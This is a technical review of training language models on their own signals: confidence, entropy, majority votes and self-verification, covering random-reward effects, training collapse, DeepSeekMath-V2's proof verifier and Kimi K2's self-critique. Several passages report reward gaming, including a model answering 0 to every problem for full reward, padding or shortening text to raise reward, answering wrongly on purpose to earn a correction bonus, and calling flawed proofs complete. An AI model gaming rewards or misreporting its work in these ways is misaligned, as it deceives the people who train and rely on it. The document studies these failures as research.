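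How training uses the score also matters. GRPO only makes confident rollouts more probable. When the researchers instead adjusted the model's probabilities directly to raise self-certainty, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Minimising entropy

A simpler confidence reward is low entropy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of lowering entropy without labels. The first fine-tunes a model to have lower entropy on its own outputs, the second uses negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and the third adjusts the model's predictions while it answers, without any training. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reinforcement learning version performed about as well as training on labelled data.

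*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from the same idea on instruction-tuned models from several families. The largest gains were on Qwen2.5-Math models that scored at or near zero before training because they struggled to follow instructions. Those gains mostly reflect the models learning to present their answers.

Entropy seems to be a riskier reward than self-certainty, because a model that repeats itself also has low entropy. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training Qwen2.5-1.5B to minimise entropy made it output the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy with either reward, but its accuracy then declined steadily with the entropy reward.

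Entropy may not have to fall for scores to rise. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* investigates an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 27.4 points on MATH-500 from a term that rewards higher entropy, with no reward for its answers. If raising and lowering confidence can both improve a score, the improvement isn't good evidence that confidence tracks correctness.

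### No Free Lunch: better format, then worse reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three confidence rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy, and the average log-probability of the tokens in a rollout. They proved that all three reduce entropy for a simplified policy. In experiments on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models, accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting level.

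They separated answers that were wrong from answers that were right but badly formatted. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the counts were:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would report a gain of 28 problems after 20 steps, although the model was getting two fewer answers right. By step 40 the model had lost 30 right answers. (The paper gives the last total as 235, which conflicts with its own breakdown. The number fell either way.)

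Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which introduce a doubt or a reason. A model is often uncertain at these points, so training that lowers entropy makes such words rarer. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. At first this helps, because a model that hesitates less finishes its answer within the length limit. Later, the model settles on its first idea too soon. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, as the researchers did not test whether restoring the words would restore accuracy.

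Instruction-tuned models gained little, and the researchers suspected their lower starting entropy was the reason. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below hardly did. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception to the rise and fall and kept improving throughout training, which Zhang and colleagues credit to its strong knowledge of mathematics.

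### Random and wrong rewards

Qwen2.5-Math's steady gains may have another cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on progressively worse rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
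| Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Under Rad and colleagues' formula, random rewards should only make the policy drift, and rewarding wrong answers should make the policy worse. A study that reported only the 27.1-point gain from majority labels would overstate its method's effect, because random rewards could produce most of that gain.

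General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of these rewards, but Llama and OLMo models usually did not improve or got worse unless the reward was informative. When Shao and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models but failed on the rest, with few exceptions.

The researchers traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing code in its answers, which they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. After training with every reward except the answer key, the model used code more often than before, and on average most of the accuracy gain came from questions where it switched to code. With the answer key, code use rose at first but later fell below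 its starting level as the model got better at reasoning in words. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without training. The same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Wrong labels can carry some information, since many are close to the right answer and matching one still requires a readable answer, but a reward decided by coin toss carries none. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which blocks updates that push a token's probability further outside a band around its old value but allows updates that bring it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* works through an example where the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2 times the old probability. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and under random rewards clipping pulls it back from either side. A token that starts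 at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can't exceed 100%, so it never crosses the upper limit and clipping can only pull it up. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve performance. Results varied widely from run to run, and some runs improved by chance.

### Memorised answers

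*Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests instead that the strengthened habit is recall. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. For both models, the rate was zero on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each a random expression with 5 or 10 operations. Training on accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the answer key changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

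The arithmetic test doesn't prove that memory explains the whole effect, because long calculations are a different skill, and a habit that helps with MATH problems may not help with them. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* provides evidence that memory doesn't fully explain the gains from confidence training. It describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. Minimising entropy on a single unlabelled example for about ten steps still improved the model substantially in mathematics, logic and coding.

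More recent studies haven't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen2.5 and attributes the gains to shortcuts that retrieve stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the prompt instead. Its researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings were accompanied by a mathematics instruction. They conclude that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi also describe work that found gains outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping bias too small to provide a signal. They consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

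### What a self-reward study has to rule out

The reported starting score can mislead as much as the reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. In most of them, the reported accuracy before training was well below the official or standardised figures for the same model. In several, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly tested. The causes were mundane, such as an unsuitable prompt format, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature or too short a length limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that Qwen-Math's accuracy depends heavily on prompt format.

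A study that claims its self-reward improves reasoning therefore needs at least four controls.

1. It should train models from several families, preferably including one with public training data. A gain found only on Qwen2.5 may come from that family's habits or memory.
2. It should train the same models on random rewards, as the later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends, and on a reward for format alone. Only the gain beyond these can count as evidence for the self-reward.
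3. It should test on problems that are newer than the model or freshly generated.
4. It should compare the trained model with the original model at its best, using a suitable prompt, a few worked examples, enough room to finish and a grader that recognises right answers in any format.

Zhao and colleagues included the first of these controls and part of the second. Random rewards greatly worsened Qwen2.5-3B's performance in their setup, so Intuitor's gain on that model was more than the effect of random rewards. But MATH and GSM8K are older than Qwen2.5, and the paper has no baseline that fixes the format.

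Intuitor's OLMo result is the most persuasive, because the model's training data is public and Shao and colleagues found that rewards for format or for wrong answers made the same model worse. Intuitor raised OLMo's MATH-500 accuracy by 7.0 points, from 30.2% to 37.2%. However, Shao and colleagues measured the same model before training at 21.4%, so the two groups' starting scores differ by 8.8 points, which is more than Intuitor's gain.

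## How far training on a model's own signals can go: a 2026 comparison of methods

Researchers tested majority voting and confidence rewards on different models and problems, and stopped training at different points, so their results are hard to compare. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five intrinsic rewards and tuned the settings for each. Unsupervised RLVR is their name for training on checkable problems without an answer key. They conclude that all intrinsic rewards sharpen a model towards what it already favoured, and that accuracy rises at first but inevitably collapses. They prove the sharpening for majority voting under certain assumptions. Their claim that collapse is inevitable is harder to accept, partly because their own appendix contains exceptions.

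### Sharpening as a kind of search

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) had already defined sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses with the highest self-reward, such as its most probable responses.

Those responses are hard to find because long answers have too many possible continuations for a full search, and picking the likeliest sentence at each step can miss the likeliest answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with sentence A 60% of the time and sentence B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, one ending follows 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the likeliest first sentence leads to A and misses the 36% answer. Self-training moves the computation for this search into training, so that the model can later give such answers directly.

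On this view, sharpening can improve a model because the model may rate good answers highly but rarely write them. The improvement depends on self-reward being a good guide to quality. The paper takes the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence that it often is.

### How a majority vote changes the odds

He and colleagues work out what happens when training repeats the sharpening many times. They use the same exact solution to the KL-penalised problem as DPO, which scales each answer's probability by exp(reward/β). With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, a majority share of p becomes

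p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is easier to read in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

The table shows three such updates with β = 1, for a majority answer that starts with a share of 0.40.

| Full updates | Majority answer | All other answers | Others' share, relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
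| 3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

The numbers are the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

### What the theorem covers

According to the theorem, the majority answer's share converges to 1, and the share of all other answers shrinks geometrically, by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. The final policy gives only the original majority answer but keeps the relative probabilities of the different lines of reasoning that lead to it.

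The theorem has two assumptions: the majority answer never changes, and every update raises its share. The second is too weak as the main text puts it. A share that went from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, halving its step each time, would rise forever without passing 0.50. The appendix uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the exact solution. The share then does converge to 1, but not at the stated rate. If each update covers exactly η of the distance, the others' share eventually shrinks per update by a factor of

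1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1, this is 0.37 if every update goes all the way and 0.94 if each goes a tenth of the way. The theorem's rate therefore applies only to full updates, while real gradient steps go only part of the way. Even for full updates, the rate applies only in the limit, as the last column of the table shows.

The derivation also measures the KL penalty in each round from the current policy. The usual penalty is measured from the original model. With a fixed majority, that would allow only one multiplication, so the share would rise from 0.40 to 0.64 and stop. This limit is weak in practice because β is usually small. He and colleagues tried a penalty with β = 0.005, which gives a multiplier of e^200, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Keeping a 40% answer below 90% would take a β of about 0.38, though the exact figure would differ because GRPO rescales the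 rewards. Their default runs had no penalty, so the formula gives no useful rate for them.

To check whether majority answers are stable, the researchers trained separately on four MATH-500 problems, using 1,024 rollouts for each. The majority answer didn't change in 50 steps on any of them. On one problem, its share rose from 12.7% at step 1 to 39.4% at step 10 and 99.8% at step 50. Their normal runs used only eight rollouts, which makes votes less reliable. If a policy gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less common answer wins 26% of eight-rollout votes and ties in another 26%.

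The theorem's bigger limitation is that it treats each problem separately. Suppose a model's single answers are right 40% of the time and its majority answers are right on 60% of the problems. If the model converged to its first majority answer on every problem, accuracy on those problems would rise to 60% and stay there. This explains the early rise and why the gains run out, but not why accuracy falls to almost zero.

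It also cannot explain how test-time reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above that of the original model's majority vote. The gap remained when He and colleagues let the original model vote with 1,024 answers, so training on some problems must have changed the model's answers to others.

The proof also covers only majority voting. For the entropy and probability rewards, the paper sketches a proof that leaves out self-certainty, because a more probable answer doesn't always have a higher self-certainty score.

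### Five rewards on one model

For the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 problems in the DAPO dataset. Each step used 64 problems, so one pass through the dataset took about 270 steps. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

With majority voting, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training with the answer key. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers varied four settings to see whether they could prevent this, and two made a large difference:

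- **Updates per batch.** The most stable runs made one update from each batch of 64 problems. When the researchers split the batch into 64 separate updates, most rollouts came from an outdated policy, and the model collapsed within 20 steps.
- **Rollouts per problem.** With 32 rollouts the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted the whole pass. More rollouts make a vote more reliable, but the researchers think they also strengthen the push towards the majority answer.

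Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Low entropy at each token | Repetitive text |
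| Average log-probability of the tokens | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 10-token answer scores 0.90 and a 100-token answer scores 0.37, so the policy can raise its reward by writing less. He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably reduce this bias. But the last reward in the table already averages them, and the policy trained on it learned to pad its answers with predictable text.

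### Single problems and wrong labels

To see what training does to individual answers, the researchers trained the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems separately, rewarding a high average log-probability. They tracked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token. After 100 passes, that answer had gone from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer the model already gave.

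Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The model then began to solve two problems it had not trained on. But the same two had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the researchers already knew that a little sharpening was enough to fix them. The result doesn't show how common the effect is.

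A larger test used 32 DAPO problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. Only one or two labels were right in a few early steps, and none were right after step 100, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The improvement is hard to interpret because He and colleagues did not train the model on random rewards for comparison. As in *Spurious Rewards*, the gains may have come from better formatting or habits that any reward would have strengthened.

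### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He et al. found that training with majority voting became less stable with more data, although more data usually makes a model more robust. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps each time. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

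Repetition did not cause the collapse, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. The researchers suggest that a model can overfit 32 problems with small, local changes, while a large set forces it to change its behaviour more generally. After 600 steps, the KL distance from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their suggestion but does not explain why a general change would cause a collapse. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, which helps explain why test-time reinforcement learning works on small benchmarks.

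Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. Problems share the model's parameters, so a change that makes one answer more likely on every problem can spread through the whole training set. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of plus on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects them. If p is the probability of plus, a majority vote among three rollouts pushes the log-odds on average by

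F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The training pushes the model towards whichever answer is already more likely. The push is strongest when an answer's probability is about 0.21 or 0.79, and weaker near 0.5 and near 0 or 1.

Suppose half the problems lean towards plus, with p = 0.62, and half lean towards minus, with p = 0.38. Their pushes on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly towards plus, the two probabilities rise to, say, 0.65 and 0.41. The plus group pushes v up by 0.068 and the minus group pushes it down by only 0.043, so v moves further towards plus. The shift keeps growing while most problems remain undecided. Once they are nearly certain, the same calculation gives a force that shrinks the shift.

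Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each problem has to become certain of its own answer before the shared shift grows large enough to reverse it. In a set of N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training, but v gets all of it. A larger set gives the shared shift more time. The critical number of problems is roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × G)

where G is ln(F at p = 0.79 / F at the start), a measure of how uncertain the model is to begin with, and 2.6 is a constant that Ding fitted to simulations. For problems that start at 0.62, G is about 0.51. With λ = 0.1, this gives about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. When a simulated model collapsed, its reward reached 0.999 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two answers.

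This states mathematically Shafayat and colleagues' conjecture that training on a small test set settles before the model can learn to give the same answer to every question. It also fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors cancel across a varied batch, because errors that push in the same direction don't cancel.

Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version compared the network's outputs for the original digits and for the two halves swapped, which cancelled any push towards the same answer on every problem. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared push back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, because Ding both removed and restored it.

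The theory is less useful for predicting when a particular network will collapse. Predictions made from the network's state before training matched the majority outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. One network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, but it still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

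The simulations also seem to conflict with the language-model results on the effect of more rollouts. In the simulations with GRPO, going from 3 to 16 rollouts per problem raised the critical number of problems from 548 to 1,557, which makes collapse less likely. In language models, He et al. saw collapse come sooner with more rollouts. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because He et al. measured how long a model lasted rather than the critical number of problems.

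### Which models last longer

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on their own votes. He and colleagues measured this with the Model Collapse Step, the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match those an answer key would give. For seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, they compared this step with how much each model gained on AIME 2024 from a pass of ordinary training with the answer key. Models that collapsed later gained more. The step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts and in one.

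With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The researchers estimate that the test generated 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with the answer key. It could be a useful way to choose a model, but only seven were tested, and the large gap between the third and fourth may account for much of the correlation. The test as defined also requires an answer key, because it compares the rewards with correct ones, although the paper describes it as needing no ground truth. A version that checked only whether the majority-vote reward had reached 1 would not need the key, but the researchers did not validate one.

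Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that success depends on the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models on 1,024 problems, using majority voting or self-certainty as the reward. Neither reward required an answer key, but the researchers used one to choose the problems, keeping only those that a model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts.

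Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains when trained with majority voting, in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer to every problem was 0. In one example, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0 and earned the full reward. Training with self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

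Wrong labels alone do not seem to explain these failures. In a separate experiment with an answer key, Rahman and colleagues replaced the answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama did worse once half were wrong. These wrong labels stayed fixed, whereas majority labels change as the policy changes.

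The same study also tested whether preparing a model differently would help. The researchers took Llama-3.2-3B before instruction tuning and trained one copy on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned both versions on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or only the final written solution. When they trained the fine-tuned models with majority voting, only those that had learned from full reasoning improved substantially, and the one also trained on the extra mathematical text improved most. Llama's architecture therefore did not make its earlier failure inevitable. However, the fine-tuning added outside information, since the researchers kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer.

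Rahman and colleagues think the important difference is whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. OpenAI's o3 judged that the written reasoning supported Llama's correct mathematics answers less often than Qwen's, and preparatory training on full reasoning narrowed this gap. The experiment is stronger evidence that this training helped than that it helped by making the reasoning support the answers, because the training could also have improved the model's mathematics in other ways.

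### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. call collapse a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Their strongest evidence is that even their most stable run failed, but that run used a single reward on a single 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Their appendix reports several exceptions. Training on self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much, whatever the number of rollouts, and it remained stable with a KL penalty. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80% of the majority-vote rewards were correct throughout a run, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was also stable. These runs lasted about one pass through the training data, so they don't rule out a later collapse. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did collapse after about 200 steps of training on self-certainty.

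Using a larger model does not seem to reliably prevent collapse. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter version. Shafayat and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed. All of these models are small compared with the leading ones, and nobody in these studies tested whether a much stronger starting model would avoid collapse.

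Other researchers have tried to change the training so that it doesn't collapse. The slowly changing teacher in Co-rewarding was stable on every training set its developers tried, though finite tests can't rule out a later collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues theoretically that majority voting and shared parameters inevitably drive a policy to one answer for every problem. Its remedy keeps the majority-vote reward but blocks updates to the final answer, so that training changes only the reasoning. The paper proves that this removes the collapse in its theoretical setting.

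That fix suits the sucrose example, where the reasoning was right and only the final answer had collapsed. It may not prevent every collapse in a real model, because the reasoning can also lead towards a constant answer. Ding tried to prevent collapse with a bonus for keeping plus and minus equally common. The bonus stopped the Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned to sort the problems by an arbitrary rule that kept the two answers balanced.

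GRPO adds to the problem because its penalty for disagreeing with the majority grows as the majority does, as *JURY-RL* (2026) points out. If seven of eight rollouts agree, each of the seven has an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65. If only the eighth is right, training strongly discourages the correct answer. When 63 of 64 agree, the penalty reaches −7.9. *JURY-RL* uses the vote only to propose an answer and a proof check to decide whether to accept it. When the check fails, a fallback reward keeps some differences between rollouts so that the policy can still learn. The proof check reintroduces ground truth, but the method then depends on problems that a proof checker can handle.

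*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating wrong labels as a fixed flaw and overlooking how they get worse during training. As they get worse, the policy can stop producing the right answer altogether. If the probability of the right answer falls to 5%, about two-thirds of eight-rollout groups won't contain it, so voting can't reward it in those groups.

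The claim that every self-reward inevitably leads to collapse is therefore too strong. Training on a majority vote that follows the current policy can collapse because a policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward, and long training on many uncertain problems makes the policy more likely to find this strategy. Preventing collapse also doesn't ensure continued improvement, since a policy whose rollouts all agree no longer learns from the vote.

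*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explores how much a few outside labels could help if they go to the problems that most need them. In one test, the researchers used the answer key to reduce the influence of wrong majority labels almost to zero while keeping the right ones. Most models then did about as well as with full supervision. Since this version needs the correct answers, which majority voting is meant to do without, it only measures the damage from wrong votes. Even with this help, a Phi model trained without a KL penalty tended to collapse.

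## DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2: large models that check their own work

A model can vote on an answer or be confident in it without examining it, but writing a verdict at least requires some examination. In 2025, two developers used such verdicts to train large models. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) to write proofs that hold up when checked for faults. For questions with no answer key, Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 (July 2025) compare its own answers with one another. Both developers first used human judgments to train the judge.

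### Why a right answer is a poor reward for a proof

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for not relying on an answer key. First, a model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky errors, and checking only the answer rewards that reasoning. Second, many problems have no final number to check. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, so even an invalid proof can end with it.

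Models trained on final answers were also bad at judging proofs, and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. That left little of the generation-verification gap that self-reward needs, so the researchers trained the judge first. They were encouraged that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution.

DeepSeek took 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had one of its earlier models write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap. The paper doesn't give the size of the sample.

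These scores trained the verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Provided that its output had the right format, it earned

1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

### Checking that the faults are real

Because this reward depends only on the score, a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, justify it with a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward. Anyone using that analysis to repair the proof would be fixing the wrong thing.

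The researchers therefore added meta-verification. Mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses on the same three-level scale, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The verifier's new reward was its old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier could now lose the reward for a correct score by inventing a fault. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also used a model to judge judgments, but had no human scores of judgments to train it on.

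On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had just been trained to get high scores from it. New scores from mathematicians would have been better evidence that the verifier was inventing fewer faults.

### Paying the model to admit a flaw

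With the verifier in place, the researchers trained a generator to write proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They made the assessment part of the reward:

R = format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the quality of the generator's written assessment, as judged by meta-verification. The format term is 1 if the answer has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

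A proof with a fatal flaw has s = 0. If the generator reports the flaw accurately and gives itself 0, it receives a reward of 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it calls the proof complete and gives itself 1, the middle term is 1 − 1 = 0, so the reward is 0. The table gives the other main cases, with m = 1 for an accurate assessment.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
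| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (small flaw) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (small flaw) | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50, depending on m |
| 1 (no flaw found) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (no flaw found) | 0 | 0.76 |

The weights matter because a poorly designed reward can encourage deliberate mistakes. Xiong and colleagues' bonus for correcting a wrong answer taught their model to answer wrongly on purpose. Here a model gains nothing by adding a flaw on purpose and reporting it, because even a falsely assessed proof earns more than the 0.24 assigned to self-assessment if its flaw is small. The best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before answering.

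When a problem is too hard for the model, the reward can only teach it to assess its proofs honestly. Suppose all eight proofs in a group score 0, but two come with an accurate assessment and six claim to be complete. With the proof score alone, every advantage in GRPO would be zero. With the full formula, the two honest answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the small weight of 0.24, so the advantages are as large as they would be if two proofs were correct and six failed.

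But the formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that omits the flaw and gives itself 1 earns 1. The prompt warns the generator, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" But the formula penalizes concealing a flaw only if the verifier detects it.

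### Repeated checks in place of mathematicians

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the verifier needs new training examples. These take mathematicians longer to score, so DeepSeek automated the scoring in three steps.

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, several meta-verifications vote on whether the fault is real.
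3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. If no analysis turns up a real fault, it gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

This method can catch a flaw even if only one analysis finds it at first, which a majority vote on the proof would not do. Confirming a reported flaw is also easier than finding it. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, eight independent analyses all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 all miss it only 0.1% of the time.

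The calculation doesn't hold when a proof has a flaw that the verifier cannot detect. Every analysis then misses the flaw, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label. More checks don't help, just as more votes don't help when the policy's most common answer is wrong.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human scoring entirely. The paper reports that the procedure's labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but doesn't give the rate of agreement or the number of analyses and votes each proof received.

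DeepSeekMath-V2 is self-rewarding only in a limited sense, because a separate verifier scored the generator's proofs during training. The generator started each round as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. Mathematicians supplied the ground truth by scoring proofs and analyses of proofs. After training, a single model did both the writing and the checking.

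### Competition results

The most reliable results come from contests, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It kept the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revised versions of each, using a different analysis for each version. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses, so it could write as many as 8,192 revised proofs per problem.

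With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. These were strong results in late 2025, though AI systems have since gone on to solve open research problems.

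Other comparisons in the paper are less convincing. On DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, DeepSeekMath-V2's single attempts scored higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's verifier graded the attempts, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with verifiers of this kind.

The generator was also tested on revising its proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, with the same verifier grading the results. Scores rose as it was allowed more attempts, up to eight in all. When the generator chose the best of 32 final proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. This is good evidence that it had learned the verifier's standard. The contests are better evidence that the standard was good, since the problems whose proofs passed all 64 checks were the ones fully solved.

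The paper doesn't report a run without the self-assessment part of the reward, so we can't tell how much of the success came from that part, the verifier, or the very large search.

### Kimi K2: ranking answers that have no key

Moonshot used answer keys and unit tests to train Kimi K2 on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, but it needed another source of feedback for creative writing, advice and open questions. Kimi's announcement of the model describes a system in which "the model acts as its own critic" and gives feedback based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer.

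The policy writes several answers to a prompt. The critic, which is also K2, compares them two at a time and ranks them, using three kinds of rubric:

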